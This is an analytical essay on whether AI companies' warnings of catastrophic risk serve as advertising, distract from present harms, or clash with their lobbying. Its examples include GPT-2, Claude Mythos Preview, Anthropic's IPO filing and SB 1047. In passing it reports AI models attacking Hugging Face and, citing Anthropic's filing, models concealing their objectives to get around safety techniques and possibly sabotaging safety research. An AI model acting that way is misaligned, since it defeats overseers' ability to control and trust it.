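The meaning of "criti-hype" has since changed. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defined it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a more serious accusation because it is aimed at executives with a product to sell, unlike the critics Vinsel described. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) covers both meanings. It lists publicity and investment among the benefits that companies get from talk of existential risk, and adds that well-meaning academics and campaigners may unintentionally promote corporate interests.

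Jones complained that journalists repeat estimates such as Evan Hubinger's 10% without asking for evidence, and give AI companies coverage that other companies would pay heavily for. That complaint is reasonable, but Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that fears of loss of control had not come true. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face three months earlier. Later in October, Anthropic told investors that its models wrote a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performed its research. AI had not yet taken over the whole process, but this is evidence that it was heading that way.

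In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna offer a broader theory. They call "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to bring great benefits, "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeated the passage nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and described the doomers' story as ultimately Big Tech's own. Under this theory, Dario Amodei's sincerity hardly matters, because a sincere doomer spreads the same belief. Lit Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, compares today's boosters with AI researchers who won military funding during the Cold War by making huge claims with little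 evidence.

The claim that doomers and boosters are two sides of the same coin has two problems. People who want a ban on superintelligence plainly don't think it is inevitable, or they wouldn't ask for one. And a belief that both groups share may be true. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that Bender and Hanna's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 but has not been updated since. The reviewer is right that their case depends on AI being weak, and AI has become much more capable.

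Some left-wing critics of the industry are also tired of this argument. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry that describing AI as a scam and doom talk as advertising is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on.

### GPT-2

Critics have accused AI companies of using warnings as advertising since at least 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs, sometimes convincingly. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

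OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, training data and training code from nearly everyone, including academic researchers. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many headlines shortened this to "too dangerous to release".

Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the results. Other researchers disliked that reporters had seen the model before they had. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers but almost no revenue, since it had no product to sell, and it gained worldwide publicity. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. These events fit the advertising theory, but nobody has shown that the warning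 brought in the money, and investors could also see that the model was better than its predecessors.

The danger turned out to be small, and withholding the full model protected people from very little. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August, two recent Brown University graduates also published their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could train with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public.

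OpenAI was closer to right about where the technology was going than about GPT-2 itself. In 2024 it reported that covert campaigns based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later models to write posts and articles, though the campaigns had not reached many people. GPT-2 is a better example of a company overestimating the danger of one model than of a company inventing a danger, because OpenAI described the kind of misuse correctly and admitted that it was unsure about the rest.

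Some of the people involved in the episode are now at Anthropic, including Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director and co-wrote the paper. According to Alexander, he led a faction at OpenAI that put safety before business, and constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. If so, at least one person behind the decision was not thinking mainly about publicity, though his colleagues may have been.

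### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit many of them. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic feared that attackers would use a model like this before anyone had time to fix the software.

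Anthropic let a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use the model, along with about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. It withheld the model from everyone else, including its ordinary customers and most independent researchers, so they could not check the company's claims about it.

Yann LeCun dismissed the drama over Mythos as self-delusion. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security tools, gave small, cheap open-weight models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Mythos had found, and reported that the models could recognise many of them. This made Mythos look less exceptional, but the test was much easier than Anthropic's because AISLE had already isolated the relevant code. Other critics suspected that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone.

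Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from general sales, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Free use is also a good way to win customers, and after the credits ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Anthropic's best public model. The company gained a lot of press coverage and a closer relationship with some of the world's largest software buyers. If it was short of computing power, it gave up fewer sales than it seems.

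The evidence that followed was very different from the evidence about GPT-2. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The Institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it fixed in a single release, while an earlier Claude model had found 22.

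The danger was real, then, but Anthropic may not have needed to keep the model from the public. Within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and the Institute found that GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete the same simulated attack. Either OpenAI was taking a risk that Anthropic would not take, or safeguards would have been enough for Anthropic's model too.

The warning about Mythos is an unusually good example of one that could sell a product, because the ability that made the model dangerous was the one customers wanted. It does not support the view that the danger was invented. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei cited Mythos as proof that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". An investor could read that as a boast, but Amodei used it to argue that the government should be able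 to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

### Share prices on 14 September 2026

Amodei's call to pace the frontier came out on a Saturday, so investors in the US stock market first had the chance to trade on it the following Monday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported these prices from that morning:

| Shares | Change |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | Down almost 6% |
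| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Down 5% to 6% |
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Up almost 2% |

The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had, while Nvidia would lose sales. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Luria also doubted there would be a slowdown, since no company had announced it would stop training models.

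Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded, so the falling share prices don't show what investors thought those two companies were worth. The falls therefore don't prove that warnings of doom fail as advertising. Their shareholders' stock prices don't help much either, since Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic, and one stock fell while the other rose.

Amodei had also said that AI was becoming dangerously capable, which might make investors expect more from it. But he asked for slower development too, which might make them expect fewer chip sales. A fall in Nvidia's share price shows at most that, for companies that sell chips, the request for a slowdown outweighed the claim about danger. A better test of the advertising theory would be a day when a company called its model dangerous without asking anyone to slow down. Something close to this happened in late March 2026,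 when details of Mythos leaked and the shares of several cybersecurity companies fell. As the theory predicts, investors apparently inferred from the report of danger that the model was powerful, and they thought it might replace those companies' products.

Other news also affected prices on 14 September. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Economists usually account for this by subtracting the whole market's movement. Subtracting the Nasdaq's 1% fall leaves a fall of a little over 2% for Nvidia, which often moves that much in a day. The falls at Intel, AMD and Marvell are harder to dismiss, and Luria's explanation for them is plausible, but one morning's trading isn't enough to confirm it.

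### Anthropic's stock market listing

The prospect of a stock market listing gives Anthropic a more direct reason to impress investors. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), published four days after Amodei's essay, argued that stories of escaped AI agents generate press and impress potential investors. By 29 September, reporters knew that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). On 26 October, the company made public its prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential shareholders.

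Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing some of the most extreme in the history of stock market listings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risk in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which also builds frontier AI. These counts include ordinary risks, such as losing important staff, so they don't measure how much each company wrote about catastrophe.

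Much of what Anthropic disclosed to investors would be strange to include in an advertisement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well it had aligned them. It also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety research or plant weaknesses in future models, and that a catastrophe might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also admitted that the return on its safety spending was unclear.

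The law explains some of this candour. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if they leave one out. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so Anthropic could hardly omit the subject. A company also has little to lose by listing too many risks. Lawyers would have insisted on much of the filing anyway, so it is weak evidence either that Anthropic's leaders are sincere or that they are running a sales campaign.

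Anthropic's founders do make a sales pitch elsewhere in the filing. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they say they founded the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". The danger thus becomes a reason to fund Anthropic in particular. Richard Seymour made a similar point in the Jacobin essay. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but he thought the industry now used the risk to justify itself, by arguing that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, conscientious people had better build it first. This explains how warnings help Anthropic more convincingly than the idea that talk of extinction impresses investors. The argument works without exaggerating what the models can do, and it would work even better if the danger were real.

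The timing proves little, because Anthropic's leaders had been warning about AI long before the company had a listing to promote. The request for a slowdown was new in September, but a fast-growing company would not normally tell investors just before a listing that its industry should grow more carefully. Coxon, whose resignation set off that week's argument, was giving up Anthropic stock, and OpenAI joined in although it had no listing due that year.

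A critic could reply that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the request. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that the company was restraining its own development. In its prospectus, Anthropic emphasised to investors that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive, which gives this reply some support. That is consistent with Amodei's position that companies should slow down together, but it also means that investors had little reason to fear that Anthropic would slow down alone. The essay may have improved the company's reputation without much lowering its expected growth.

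### Whether it would be good business

Alexander wrote that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb", and there are good reasons to agree. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and telling people that it may kill them is unlikely to make it more popular. The bill that Bernie Sanders promised in September would ban what Anthropic is trying to build. Anthropic lists regulation and damage to its reputation among the risks to its business, and its own warnings make both more likely. If the company only wanted to look powerful, it could publish its models' scores on difficult tests and let customers try them. Nvidia and Meta have raised or earned enormous sums while their leaders rejected calls for a slowdown, so the industry doesn't need warnings of doom to attract money.

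Some businesses sell danger. An arms manufacturer, for example, wants its customers to know how destructive its missiles are. Governments and security companies may see a model like Mythos the same way, so a warning about its abilities would be a good advertisement to them. But Anthropic and OpenAI's statements about their agents are closer to saying that a missile sometimes chooses its own targets, which no arms manufacturer boasts about.

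Critics also made accusations of salesmanship before the products existed. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses critics who thought Elon Musk was raising fears about AI to increase sales, and replies that he had donated $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of this. The donation was a small part of his fortune, but it is hard to see what it would have helped him sell.

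Alexander's objection works well against the idea that executives planned to frighten people into buying AI, but much less well against Serazio's version, which doesn't require a plan. A company may issue a warning because its leaders are worried, and lose some customers and political support as a result, while investors who hear the warning still come to expect more from its models. Measuring whether the company gains overall would require comparing how much money it raised with how much it would have raised if it had kept quiet, and nobody has found a good way to do that.

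## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Warnings of extinction could do damage even if nobody profits from them. People have limited attention, and focusing on a catastrophe that may never happen leaves them less for what AI does now. Critics who argue this are usually concerned about surveillance, discrimination, military use and the effects of data centres on surrounding areas.

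Critics who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms are making a factual claim that people care less about those harms, or do less about them, than they would if nobody talked about extinction. They are also judging that this is bad, which depends on how likely extinction is. If AI really might kill everyone, some loss of attention to present harms could be worth it. Evidence about attention can settle only the factual claim, and the answer may differ for the public, the press and legislators.

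### The argument since 2023

The best-known early version of this argument came within days of the 2023 pause letter, from four researchers who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, namely exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output.

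That June an editorial in the journal Nature called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject of extinction, but it doesn't show that people can discuss extinction without neglecting present harms. Price thought regulators would have to deal with both.

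Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, made the argument again in September 2026, saying that talk of unproven threats put Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position than talk of data centres, surveillance or warfare. ABC News also included "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the subjects she thought the companies were avoiding. That example is odd, because Amodei had cited the attack on Hugging Face as a main reason for slowing down, so his warning about the future also drew attention to a present harm.

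Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of tech executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She thought the warnings were convenient for the executives whether or not they believed them. But the opposition grew during more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, so they can't have been very effective at suppressing it.

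Some people who make the distraction argument have commercial interests of their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved our full attention, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. A company that expects rules on frontier AI to restrict its models has a reason to draw attention away from extinction risk, while a company with an unpopular data centre might prefer to discuss superintelligence.

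### What extinction headlines did to readers' concerns

The best evidence about the public comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

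Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, on a single subject: existential risks, immediate harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they would be. Only the June experiment used all three ratings.

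The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If worrying more about existential risk made people worry less about immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
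| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

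(A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines really made no difference. Researchers raise it when they run many tests, and usually take a result seriously below 0.05.)

Six of the seven ratings rose, though only the February rise was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only real sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The June experiment had more participants and found no fall. Based on its published figures, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

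The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its numbers support. Hoes and Gilardi repeat that claim in their introduction and discussion, but when they summarize the results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They don't seem to have been trying to defend the people who warn of extinction. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

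The experiments measured concern, which is only part of attention. Someone can rate every danger as extremely serious and still have limited time and money to divide among them. Some participants also ranked the risks, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings to judge the distraction claim. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than the coverage in September 2026 provided.

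Nobody seems to have replicated the experiments yet. A review from that month, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still calls the question contested. It says the result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. If they are right, such warnings may draw little public attention away from present harms. Campaigners who talk about extinction may still be wasting effort that would have achieved more elsewhere.

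### Space in the news

The argument is more plausible when applied to the press, because a front page has limited space. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complained that the media spent a week on doomsday after Coxon's resignation without using words such as "corruption" and "deregulation". He thought the coverage hid the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer work.

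Bode worries that people read about extinction instead of, say, an insurer's faulty algorithm. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't address this worry, because they compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. Even if reading about extinction doesn't change how people rate other dangers, coverage of it could still replace stories that might have worried them about those dangers.

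Testing Bode's claim would require counting stories about present harms before, during and after a wave of extinction coverage, and adjusting for the rise in all AI coverage when there is major AI news. His evidence is a few headlines from one week. In the two weeks before Lennard's essay, the New York Times and the Guardian covered a ban on AI in New York schools, wastewater from data centres and opposition to the centres, so present harms were in the news, though they may have received less coverage for a few days.

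Bode's complaint also depends on his view that the danger is imaginary. Coxon's announcement was about self-improving superintelligence, but Bode described Coxon as believing that software would gain "full human-level awareness". An AI system doesn't need awareness to break into a company's servers. Bode accepted that criminals might use AI agents to make biological weapons or attack a power grid, and he thought the alarm about automated hacking was broadly genuine. An editor who shared only those concerns would still have good reason to run some of the stories he disliked.

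### The Bletchley summit

Critics who say that warnings of extinction have distracted governments often point to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance said the meeting would focus on loss of control and on misuse of AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks. The government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought countries could better address these through their own policies and existing international bodies such as the OECD.

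More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised the AI summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and trade union federations from Britain, the United States and Europe, called it a "closed door event, overly focused on speculation" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech*). They wanted it to address harms such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Eleven organisations that attended then published a similar letter, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. One of their leaders, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the group worried that the summit's focus "might distract", a more cautious claim than most critics made.

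The UK government's programme for the first day listed four sessions on risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society, which included elections, bias, crime and inequality. Critics can fairly say that present social harms got only one session, but so did loss of control, the danger most closely tied to extinction. The misuse session also partly concerned the present, since it concluded that models like GPT-4 already made some attacks slightly easier.

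The summit discussions also did not treat extinction as settled. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries, participants in the session on loss of control concluded that existing models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would escape human control. People concerned about present harms also borrowed the word "existential" from talk of extinction. The summary of the session on society described frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In London the same day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

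Ministers probably spent more of the summit on future risks than on present harms. It is less clear that this took time away from present harms, because without the alarm about frontier AI there might have been no summit. The critics' complaint about access holds whatever was on the agenda, because the government planned for only about 100 participants and gave some of those places to AI companies, so unions and rights groups had less chance to influence ministers than the companies did.

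### What the laws cover

The early AI rules that followed the warnings of extinction were not mostly about catastrophe, which suggests that the warnings had not taken over lawmaking. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the testing of very large models. *High Anx-AI-ety* describes how the European Union's AI Act restricts biometric identification and the use of AI to decide who gets a job or a public service. The Act also makes developers of general-purpose models disclose information to regulators.

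In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions to argue that the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is largely unsupported. They add that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from an interested party, but Newsom's decisions on the bills are public record.

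These examples rule out the strongest version of the claim, that warnings of extinction make governments forget present harms. They don't show how many more laws governments would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also stop in 2024, before the loudest warnings, and a deepfake law is easy to pass. Shoker's main example was military AI, which the EU's Act exempts, but governments had reasons unrelated to extinction for keeping their armed forces out of the Act.

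Some legislators also accept the distraction argument. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### Rules that start above today's products

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, noticed that OpenAI's calls for regulation always had a qualifier, such as "artificial general intelligence" or "models that exceed a particular threshold". The qualifier excludes everything the company already sells. A law limited in this way could fail to address present harms even if voters and legislators cared deeply about them.

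This was a fair reading in 2023, because Altman hadn't specified the threshold for his proposed licence and nobody could tell whether it covered ChatGPT. But a threshold just above today's models doesn't protect a company for long unless it keeps being raised, because the company's next model will probably cross it.

What the rules cover matters more than the threshold. In June 2026, Amodei asked for tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Models that companies already had could pose some of those dangers, so West's objection about thresholds is weaker here. But the tests didn't cover discrimination or surveillance, and a program that rejects job applicants can do harm even if it is far too small to count as frontier AI.

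Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the California bill, saying that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also worried about burdening the state's AI companies. His veto kept the bill's requirements from applying to the largest models and did not regulate the smaller ones.

A narrow rule for frontier AI doesn't harm people who face discrimination now if legislators can also pass a law to protect them. The rule becomes a problem when a company offers it as a substitute for such a law and opposes laws that would cover the products it already sells.

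## Whether companies lobby for the rules they call for in public

Revell (2026) reports in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were all calling for AI safety measures in September 2026. A company gives up nothing by calling for regulation in general. Whether it helps a particular bill that is close to passing is better evidence of what it wants.

If a company sincerely wants regulation, it should support binding rules when they are proposed, including some that would reduce its profits or limit its freedom. These burdens matter because a company can have selfish reasons to support a rule that hurts its competitors more or requires only what it already does. Some bills are bad, so even a company that wants regulation will oppose some of them, and opposition should count heavily against it only if it habitually opposes whatever is proposed. This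 test applies only to companies that have asked for regulation.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for uses of AI that it classes as "high risk", such as hiring. In 2022 European lawmakers were still deciding whether to class general-purpose models as high risk, since customers could use them for almost anything. If they had, developers like OpenAI would have had to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

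Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told officials. Three OpenAI employees met the European Commission in June 2022 and said they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

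The white paper also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its output for a human's. It asked for permission to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

OpenAI got most of what it asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Instead, it gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Lawmakers also added an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying affected the result.

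Some of these requests were reasonable. Drafting a job description is much less risky than rejecting an applicant, and a developer shouldn't have to wait months to fix a dangerous fault. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for licences, so the company may have changed its mind. A spokesperson told Perrigo that European officials had asked for OpenAI's views, that the Act had since changed a lot, and that OpenAI supported the separate category for foundation models.

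The white paper's use of OpenAI's own safety measures is more suspicious. It described them at length and implied that they should be enough to keep the company's models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that companies boast about their precautions but refuse to have them made the legal minimum. If OpenAI was already taking these precautions, a law requiring them would have changed little for the company, except to add paperwork and prevent it from stopping. A Commission source also said that at the June meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

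Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than the model's developer. This might have made AI less safe, according to a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the mathematical model, a developer decides how safe and how capable to make a general-purpose system, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, probably because the developer can leave the safety work to the specialist, who now has to do it anyway. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together. This does not show what would have happened in Europe, but it gives lawmakers a reason to be wary when developers ask for regulation of their customers instead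 of themselves.

The final Act did put duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The Act was already law by then, so signing was mostly a choice about how to comply.

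### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, is a better test. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that probably no existing model had crossed. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for violations.

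The AI Now Institute describes these as baseline requirements for "a very narrow class of advanced models". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had already made similar promises voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety plans, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. SB 1047 would have let someone other than the company enforce such promises.

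OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill, and that companies could not escape it by moving away because it applied to anyone doing business in California. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no binding rule over this one. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked for a much stricter rule, under which an agency could take away a company's licence.

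Google and Meta also sent letters opposing the bill. Meta mainly objected that the bill would discourage open-weight releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. This was a real problem for the way Meta distributed its models, and Meta had not been asking for strict regulation, so its opposition was at least consistent.

Musk called the bill "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it. The bill would have covered xAI's future models as well as its competitors', so he was accepting a burden on his own company. But he was suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so he might have welcomed a rule that slowed everyone down.

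Anthropic told lawmakers in July that it would support the bill if they changed it. It wanted to remove the state's power to punish companies for poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and to rely instead on companies' fear of liability after a catastrophe. It also wanted to drop a new state agency for frontier models. In August, Wiener accepted some of these requests. The amended bill had no new agency, and the attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties before harm occurred or was imminent, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

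A critic could fairly say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then didn't quite endorse it, but Amodei's letter still helped the bill's supporters, since it undercut the claim that no frontier company could live with the requirements. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also urged Newsom to sign it. They were asking for a rule that their employers opposed, which is good evidence that the researchers' support for regulation was not company strategy. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

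### Safety research as a reason to wait

In his letter about SB 1047, Amodei also argued that the science of testing AI models was very new, which he called "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023, when it said officials should help develop evaluation methods that were still "nascent".

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote both statements as examples of how safety work can help companies resist oversight. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished using computer code to avoid a law from lobbying to change it. Yew and Judge think AI companies use technology to do both. For example, a company might encrypt personal data or train a model on synthetic data, partly so that privacy laws no longer apply. Google told EU officials that they should encourage privacy-enhancing technologies,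 and that these technologies would make it harder for companies to prove they had met the Act's requirements for training data.

Yew and Judge argue that companies describe safety tests differently depending on the audience. In their account, companies present the tests as rigorous when they promise to take precautions if a model passes some threshold of danger. When legislators consider making those precautions compulsory, companies say the science is immature and needs more research. The research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible, and legislators can put off the law. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a bigger fire of fuel.

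The two descriptions of the tests do not necessarily conflict. A test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a good reason for precautions, but a model might still be dangerous if the test finds nothing, because the testers may have missed something. A company could therefore honestly rely on the tests to trigger its own precautions while doubting that legislators should write the tests into law. But this only justifies leaving the details flexible, and SB 1047 left them fairly flexible, since each developer would have written its own safety plan. The argument was therefore a weak reason to reject the whole bill.

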